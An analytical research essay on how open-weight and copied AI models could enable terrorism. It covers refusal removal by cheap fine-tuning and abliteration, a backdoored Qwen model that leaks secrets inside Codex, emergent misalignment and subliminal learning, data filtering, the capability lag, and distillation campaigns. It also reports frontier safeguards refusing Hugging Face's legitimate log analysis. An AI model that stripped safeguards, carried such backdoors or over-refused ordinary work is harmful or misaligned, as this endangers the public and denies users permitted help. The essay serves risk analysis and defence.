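In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave AutoGPT, an early piece of agent software, the goals of destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The attempt failed. Dickson concludes that somebody will sooner or later try every possible use of AI agents, however destructive. The episode shows that there has been at least one attempt, but it is very little evidence of how many are serious, since the developer may have been joking.

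The calculation doesn't require every operator to pose the same risk. If 9,990 of them would never cause a catastrophe and the other ten each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 9.6%. This case is more realistic and slightly more hopeful, because the police would only have to find ten people. Bostrom worries about people who are both able to cause mass destruction and want to. Amodei makes a related argument in a passage quoted in Dickson's 2026 post. He says that making a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, which most lone attackers, who are disturbed people, lack, but that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could supply it.

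The assumption of independence matters much more. The operators may all be using the same model, and nobody may know whether it is good enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case each operator's yearly chance of causing one is 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is zero. The total risk then changes even though each operator's average risk stays the same as before. The risk could also fall over the years as defences improve, or rise as agent software gets better and more people use it.

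| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operators, constant risk | 9.5% | 63% |
| Everything depends on whether one shared model is good enough | 6.3% | 10% |
| Independent operators, risk halves every year | 9.5% | 18% |
| Independent operators, risk grows by a fifth every year | 9.5% | 93% |

The ten-year risk can be anywhere from 10% to 93% for the same average starting risk per operator. The 63% figure is right only if each year is an independent draw and nobody learns anything. The 10% figure is less comforting than it looks, because if the shared model does turn out to be good enough, the world should expect about one catastrophe a year until somebody finds a defence.

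The operators can also influence each other through imitation. Bostrom thinks one successful attack would give many other people the idea. This mainly raises the number of catastrophes that follow the first. It could make the first more likely only if a smaller attack inspired it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that more wars outside the great powers would probably also increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mostly because more attempts would succeed. The effect could be smaller or much larger, especially for biological attacks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to such estimates in *Dark Speculation*. They think the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot even list the possible disasters, and estimating probabilities does not help with events nobody has thought of.

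### Harms that arrive gradually

Some people who worry a great deal about AI are fairly relaxed about open models. They expect criminals to misuse each new model as soon as it appears, so the public learns what it can do while the damage is still small, and governments have time to respond before models get much stronger. A closed model can become extremely capable inside a company without anyone outside trying to misuse it, so the first visible harm may be large.

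Events in 2026 partly support those who focus on the leading companies' models. The Harvard Gazette reports hundreds of break-ins at companies and government bodies in the United States and Australia, all by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google had built. None of the break-ins required an outsider running a downloaded model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

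How much warning this gives depends on the mix of small and large harms and on how quickly people react. Suppose a certain kind of attack does limited damage 100 times for every time it causes a catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe comes before any of the smaller attacks is only about 1%. But if governments wait for 50 smaller attacks before acting, the chance that the catastrophe happens first is about 39%.

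Harmful uses of AI may go unnoticed. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told her that the group had used AI since 2023 to make its bombs more lethal, learn how to arm drones and study its failed attacks. Juelich says that none of the known cases has yet been catastrophic. The view that aligning the most capable models is enough relies on harm from weaker ones being slow and possible to detect. This harm was both, yet it continued for about three years while most of the attention went to propaganda.

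The case also complicates the argument that weaker systems leave a gap, because the group was using the major frontier systems. Better safeguards at the leading companies would have hindered it. The group would plausibly then have switched to open models, but that is a guess.

Some harms have no smaller versions. In Bostrom's example of a germ that kills billions after one release, each attempt either fails, perhaps unnoticed, or succeeds completely, and nobody can learn from the first success in time. This makes the view that aligning the most capable models is enough much more persuasive for hacking and fraud, where thousands of minor crimes come before a major one, than for contagious disease.

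A quick response could also do harm. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. In an account quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the company says it then worked out what had happened using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later found that the attackers were probably its own agents. If a government had restricted open models after an earlier scare, it would have taken away the model that Hugging Face used.

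### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to work out how. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI will come about, whether by hacking, biology or chemistry. Such predictions are useful because arguments about what might happen are hard to settle. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

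In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper said the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He said that a company that controls all access to its model and uses every available safeguard well can make it very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure. The developer of an open model has far fewer reliable tools.

Only half of that prediction supports the claim that weaker systems leave a gap. An attack with an open-weight model would show that good work at the leading laboratories doesn't cover every dangerous model. If the attacker used a badly protected closed model instead, the obvious remedy would be for its developer to adopt the protections that careful companies already use. The prediction fails if someone gets through the full set of protections on a well-defended model, which would be bad for both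 sides.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Because open models stay about six months behind the most capable ones, he expects an open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He thinks this will be a shock to cybersecurity, though perhaps a temporary one. If such a model arrives and does little damage, the absolute-threshold argument will look weaker for hacking.

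It may be hard to tell who was right, because a company has records of what its customers asked, but a person who runs an open model at home leaves no records with anyone else. Hugging Face said at first that it did not know whether the agents attacking it ran on a hosted model or an open one. Known cases of misuse may therefore overrepresent closed models, which are easier to trace.

A major attack can also be far smaller than a catastrophe as defined here. An attack that killed 60 people with the help of an open model would confirm the prediction and be strong evidence that weaker systems can get people killed. Whether they could also lead to millions of deaths would still depend on the weapon and on how well people could defend against it.

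## Whether safety training survives modification and copying

The first of the five conditions for a catastrophe is that the derivative system lacks the original's safety. This condition is easy to meet for refusals, and an open-weight model stripped of them can usually still do nearly everything it could before.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict trillions of words of text, which gives it most of the knowledge it will ever have of chemistry, programming and other subjects. Safety training comes afterwards and is much shorter. It teaches the model to recognise and refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

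The West Point article *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines which requests it will fulfill. Safety training mostly changes the disposition. So someone who wants a dangerous answer from a safe model only has to stop it from refusing, which takes far less data and computing power than teaching it chemistry.

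### What it costs to remove refusals

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that ten examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning were enough to remove the safety behaviour from a commercial model that its developer was still serving to customers. It also reports that cutting the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1% took a single graphics card and less than $200.

These could be unusually weak models, but *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The most damaging was usually jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning that builds on known tricks for getting past refusals. Defences that developers had added during safety training largely failed. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), the researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21. Post-training,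 the stage that includes safety training, seemed to change resistance to tampering in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so a developer can't assume that what worked for somebody else's model will work for its own.

Abliteration is about as effective. In the pilot study behind *Guardrails Under Test*, two models stripped of their safety training this way complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. The tools are free, and stripping a small model takes minutes. Stripped copies of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, and now take less than three, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

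Large models are harder to strip of their refusals and much harder to run at home, but neither difficulty is a lasting obstacle. Researchers have removed refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and a company with enough hardware can sell access to a stripped model that its customers could never run themselves. A start-up called Abliteration already does something like this. The Chinese-language outlet 商傳媒, in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), reports that the company is offering a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, for work that includes offensive hacking. The company's models still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, which shows that whoever holds the weights can decide which refusals to keep.

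The company says its version keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability, but it has an interest in saying so. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that it is uncertain whether abliteration works at frontier scale, and that it often makes a model perform worse. This loss in performance would offer some protection, but only temporarily. If removing a model's safety training reduces its ability by as much as open models gain in two months, the modified version reaches a dangerous level of ability two months later than it otherwise would.

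Some open models refuse few requests even before anyone modifies them. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Fewer refusals can also make a model more useful. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack because it would analyse the logs.

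People with legitimate purposes also want models that don't refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a soldier with a legitimate question about terrorist tactics must get an answer. The researchers measured how often 31 public models refused military requests, then abliterated a military model to see whether that solved the problem. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a researcher points out that police may want a model stripped of its refusals to simulate an attack. So methods for removing refusals will probably keep improving even if criminals lose interest in them.

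### Tech Against Terrorism's test of 134 models

The most direct public evidence on stripped models comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In October 2026 it published the second edition of its benchmark. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134. Each ranked model received 627 requests that somebody planning an attack might make. ENTER.CO describes these as a little over 200 requests in three versions. In one the user openly claims to be a terrorist, in another the request is part of a clandestine operation, and in the third the user claims to be a safety researcher.

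The score, out of 100, measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. By that standard, 81 models failed. Another 51 gave some useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), and only two, both from Anthropic, passed.

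Because a single answer to a mass-casualty request fails a model, the number of failures makes the models look worse than they usually behave. If the test included 300 such requests, a model that answered one in a thousand on average would still have about a 26% chance of failing. The scores are more informative than the number of failures, especially where the organisation tested the same model before and after abliteration.

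Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safety training intact and about 3 after abliteration removed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The underlying model and the benchmark were the same, so abliteration is the only plausible explanation for the drop. All 13 abliterated models in the test failed. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 in its original form and refused to help a self-declared terrorist set up a fake charity. The abliterated version suggested 12 tactics.

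Unmodified models gave a usable answer 16.9% of the time to a user who claimed, without proof, to be a safety researcher, compared with just under 2% for one who claimed to be a terrorist. Somebody willing to lie can therefore already get a usable answer about one time in six. Abliteration raises that to nearly every time, without the user needing to lie.

Tech Against Terrorism also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, though this count, like the earlier ones, probably includes many duplicates. The organisation wants public repositories to prohibit models stripped of their safeguards. Yacine Jernite, who heads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that he welcomed the benchmark, but that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful" and that some of the report's recommendations were incompatible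 with open research.

The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, but doesn't test whether anybody could act on it. A confident recipe for a toxin that doesn't work would count against a model just as much as one that does. The earlier pilot went somewhat further by comparing the answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond this, and nine gave accurate practical instructions, including for making explosives. This is evidence of some marginal risk, though mostly of harm on the scale of a bomb.

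The October report also found no terrorists or extremist groups using the models it describes, except for a self-described National Socialist who had given a stripped model a persona and was selling access to it for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. Tech Against Terrorism's own incident tracker, which covers AI tools in general, lists more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. Either attackers have mostly managed without stripped models so far, as the Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed did, or nobody has traced the stripped models they used.

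### Safety that people lose without meaning to

Merging a model with another or compressing it can accidentally weaken its protections, just as ordinary fine-tuning can. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that the model may still perform as well as before on ordinary tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. In that case, a firm that tests only the quality of its contract summaries will not notice that the protections have weakened.

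One likely reason is that fine-tuning on contracts rewards the model for good summaries and never for refusing a request for a nerve agent. If a change to the weights slightly improves the summaries but badly damages the refusals, training still favors it. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data should help, but the firm has to know it needs them.

A firm may also download a copy that somebody has altered. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding software and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

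Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend digital signatures, which let a user check that a file is exactly the one the developer published. Checking the signature protects a firm from a tampered copy of a good model. It doesn't stop someone who wants the tampered copy from using it, or protect anyone from an original that was unsafe when its developer signed it.

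Fine-tuning can also change a model's aims. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

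The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not the cause, and the implied deceit seems to matter. The insecure-code model also refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them, even though its answers to innocent questions were more sinister. A model can therefore keep many of its refusals while its apparent aims get worse, and a benchmark like Tech Against Terrorism's would miss most of the damage.

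It is hard to say how much this affects the risk of a catastrophe. The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected because those questions brought out the effect, and the effect was weaker in the open models they tried. A model that says something monstrous in a conversation is also very different from one that pursues it over weeks of work. But the people who modify weaker systems are the least likely to run the tests that would reveal a change in aims.

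### Whether good traits pass from teacher to student

Distillation can teach a student model the teacher's skill but very little about when to withhold it, because the builder chooses which questions to ask and which answers to keep. If the answers include refusals, the student will learn to refuse in similar cases. But a builder who wants a model that programs well will ask the teacher for programs, throw away any refusals and never ask about nerve agents.

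Training a model on another model's answers could affect its safety even when the answers contain nothing about safety. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

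They repeated the experiment with a teacher model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and filtered numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, out of the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions. A builder who read the training data carefully would see nothing wrong with it.

The mathematics is simpler than the result suggests. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

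η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. This means that learning to copy lists of numbers can also move the student towards a preference for owls.

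The calculation applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so an honest or careful teacher should pull its student towards honesty or care. But it depends on both models starting with the same weights, and in the experiments the effect largely disappeared when they came from different base models. Most people who copy a closed model don't have its weights and have to start from somebody else's, which rules out the effect for them. The effect might help within one open family, for example when a firm distils a carefully trained version of Llama into a copy of the Llama model it came from.

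Even then, the result gives only the direction of one small step. The student may move slightly towards the teacher's good habits and then lose them when the builder trains it on something else. A liking for owls is also much simpler than a refusal that has to hold when a user keeps lying. A frontier laboratory therefore has little reason to expect its model's good character to spread to copies made elsewhere, unless the people making them want it to.

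### Keeping the knowledge out

Refusals may be easy to remove because the model keeps the underlying knowledge, so developers have also tried to remove that knowledge after pretraining, with methods called unlearning. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that people can reverse these methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. This suggests that unlearning mostly suppresses the knowledge instead of removing it.

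In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on it from scratch, and then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models held up well against fine-tuning on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the existing methods could withstand. The filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities and took less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien co-wrote, notes that the filter also threw out many harmless documents.

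How big an obstacle is that to an attacker? The computing power needed to train a model is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A leading chip from 2025 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this would take about nine hours and cost tens of dollars in rental fees. For a model a hundred times larger, it would cost a few thousand dollars, which would still deter almost nobody. Gathering the text is harder, since 300 million tokens is about 2,000 books, and the attacker would have to find suitable ones. An attacker may need even more text, because the researchers tried no more than 300 million tokens and the protection had not fully given way.

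Only one group has to succeed, however, because it can then publish the retrained model for everybody else.

Filtering has a more serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A user with a folder of scientific papers, or agent software that searches the web, can therefore get around some of the protection without further training the model. Filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for, which may describe most amateurs but not trained biologists.

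Later work has made the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model, throughout pretraining, to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical research papers as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance. If the same factor applied to biological weapons, the 2,000 books would become 40,000, which might be more than exist on the subject. But the model was very small, and an attacker might do nearly as well by training on the same books repeatedly.

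There is less evidence about specialised models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filtering, so it isn't clear how much of the protection the fine-tuning undid.

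Filtering suits biology better than hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the existing studies that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Results also depend on the method, since one version had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer can remove much of virology and still sell an excellent programming assistant, but the equivalent for hacking would be to remove programming, which many customers are paying for. A model that can find software flaws to repair them can also do much of an attacker's work.

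Hacking skill can also come from practice. A developer can let a model try to break into a test machine thousands of times and reward the attempts that work, because it is immediately clear whether each one succeeded. The model then learns techniques that were never in its training text. It can't practice on viruses this way, since somebody would have to run each experiment in a laboratory and wait for the result. So gaps in a model's knowledge of biology are more likely to remain.

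Filtering protects only models whose developers choose to use it, and anyone who wants the filtered biology could get it from a single equally capable model trained without filtering. *Deep Ignorance* does offer willing developers a way to publish a model whose safety is harder to remove, which refusal training did not.

### How to measure inheritance

To test whether safety passes from one model to another, researchers would need two versions of the same parent model, one with safety training and one without. Independent teams would make the same modifications to both, such as fine-tuning on legal documents, compression, or distillation into a smaller model. Researchers would then compare the safety of the resulting models. The version without safety training serves as a control, because a student model can learn to refuse from other sources, including the many AI refusals already on the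 web.

If *P* is the parent's safety score and *D* the derivative's, the share of the safety that passes on is

*h* = (*D*ₛₐfₑ − *D*ₚₗₐᵢₙ) / (*P*ₛₐfₑ − *P*ₚₗₐᵢₙ)

Suppose the safe parent scores 97 and the plain one 20, while their derivatives score 60 and 15. Then *h* is 45/77, or about 58%. Someone who looked only at the safe parent's derivative might credit the parent with all 60 points. The researchers should calculate *h* separately for refusals and for answers that reveal the model's aims, since *Emergent Misalignment* found that a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

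Deliberate removal needs a different measure, because an attacker will keep going until the score falls. A useful one is how much dangerous ability a skilled team can recover for $100, $10,000 or $1 million, with web search and agent software. A protection is good enough if the model stays below the danger threshold at the largest budget a likely attacker has. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test before release how hard it is to remove their models' safety training, and to publish the results. *Guardrails Under Test* estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether people can remove the safety training from a frontier open-weight model.

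Frontier laboratories could start the first measurement now, since they can compare their models before and after safety training. The most useful test would be distillation into a student from a different model family, because most people who copy a closed model have to do it that way. If *h* is close to zero there, aligning the teacher better will not make those copies safer.

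## How far weaker systems trail and what time that gives

A careless builder can usually remove a model's safety training or never add any. People are then protected for a while because the builder's model isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The second condition for a catastrophe is that the model becomes capable enough, and the third is that this happens before protection is in place. The capability lag largely determines when both conditions are met.

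Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that first matched an open-weight model's test score and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends on which closed model they choose, because the open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, has 153.5. Kimi's lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which it had overtaken, and five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to pass Kimi's score.

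Epoch counts in the second way, and repeated the count for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated the open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag under this generous rule was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to score higher in its main calculation.

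The average gap in ability was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure needs some caution. Epoch gives two reasons why it may be too low. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests, and the leading labs don't always release their most capable models.

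### Why the estimates differ

Two governments have run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested hacking, programming, science and mathematics. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking.

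The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI in October 2026. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry measured GLM-5.3 on a hacking version of Epoch's index, which Epoch built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

| Source | Open models | Tests | How it matched them | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
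| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General index | Last day the frontier was not significantly better | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | When the closed frontier had the same score | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Closed model with a similar success rate | 4–5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Closed model that got equally far | Just under 7 months |
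| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects combined | Closed model with similar estimated ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Closed model with similar estimated ability | About 4 months |

Epoch's figures seem to show open models further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI's figures point the other way. This is probably partly because Barry tested a later model, after the frontier had moved unusually fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and Epoch puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. AISI warns that its own figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps.

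GLM-5.3 came out in August. If Barry is counting from that release, six to seven months earlier is January or February, so the model had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that models with similar abilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. Both can be right, because a model may be able to build a complete attack by itself, which is what matters for a danger threshold, but succeed less often than Mythos Preview.

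The measured lag depends on the choice of test at least as much as on the date. On CAISI's three sets of school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about the same as GPT-5.5, but those tests have become too easy to reveal any lag. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai, however, claims that GLM-5.2 falls between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

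So the true lag, though still well under a year, is more likely to be at the upper end of these estimates than the lower end, at least for work that developers can't practise for in advance.

### From lag to unprotected time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, and Helen Toner's name for much the same thing is an adaptation buffer. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly defenders use it. Let *w* be the delay before they start work, *P* the time they need to put protection in place and *L* the lag, all counted in months from the day a frontier model reaches the dangerous ability. Then

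unprotected time = max(0, *w* + *P* − *L*)

Suppose weaker systems trail by five months. If defenders start at once and need three months, they finish two months early and nobody is exposed. If they need twelve months, people are exposed for seven months.

| Delay before starting (*w*) | Protection takes 3 months | Protection takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months exposed | 7 months exposed |
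| 3 months | 1 month exposed | 10 months exposed |
| 6 months | 4 months exposed | 13 months exposed |

If a protection takes twelve months of work and there is no delay, a four-month lag leaves eight months of exposure and a seven-month lag leaves five. The disagreement between the estimates therefore changes the exposure by about three months, while the difference between a quick protection and a slow one changes it by much more. For judging whether aligning the strongest models is enough, it is more useful to study how long it takes to repair a hospital's computers or build a vaccine factory than to estimate the lag more precisely.

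Laboratories have some control over *w*. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before making anything like it widely available, which let them start early. If a laboratory keeps the danger secret, *w* can be as long as the lag itself.

The formula also assumes that the frontier model itself does no harm in the meantime. If criminals can get past its safeguards, exposure starts on the first day and the lag doesn't help.

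Using an average lag makes the outlook seem better than it is. Suppose protection takes six months in all, and the lag is equally likely to be three months or nine. In half the cases people are exposed for three months, and finishing three months early in the other half doesn't make up for it. The average exposure is therefore a month and a half, whereas calculating from the average lag of six months would give zero.

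A lag also helps only with flaws that already exist when the frontier model first becomes able to find them. Once a capable open model is available, attackers can use it on every new flaw immediately. Publishing a repair can show them where to look. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox repairs into exploits before the repairs reached users. For flaws like these, *L* is zero, and people are exposed until the repair arrives.

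### Cheaper training and copied methods

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level each year. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money, so those who spend the most can stay ahead.

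The access effect brings dangerous abilities within reach of more people, while the performance effect gives the defenders a stronger model. Both happen at once, which helps explain why the two sides can disagree about the same industry.

If the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor *g* each year, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after

ln *k* / ln *g* years

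Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats tenfold as a typical gap in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If costs fall threefold a year, a tenfold gap should leave the follower about two years behind. For a lag of five months, costs would have to fall about 250-fold a year, so the followers must be getting help from something besides falling costs.

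Weaker developers catch up partly by copying methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Much of the value lies in knowing that a method works, because followers then know which experiments to fund. But even a follower who understands a new method on the day it appears still has to train a model, which might take three months. The leaders can also copy useful ideas from open models. Epoch doubts that copying methods is enough to overcome a tenfold gap.

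### Distillation campaigns

Distillation helps the follower more. Epoch tentatively estimates that it lets a follower get several times as much out of the same computing power. If the factor is five, a tenfold gap in computing power is effectively twofold, and costs need to fall only about fivefold a year for the follower to trail by five months.

Distillation works less well for small student models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A student model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their builders targeted and poorly elsewhere. Learning to reason in many different settings usually takes much trial and error of the student's own.

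Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Most of the distillation requests concerned programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material.

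Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is right, copying starts about a day after release, and most of the remaining lag is the time needed to train and test the student model.

According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

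Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. But this is one company's account of its competitors, and Anthropic also uses it to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the students improved. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but by its own count MiniMax did by far the most copying, while the open models leading the estimates above come from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

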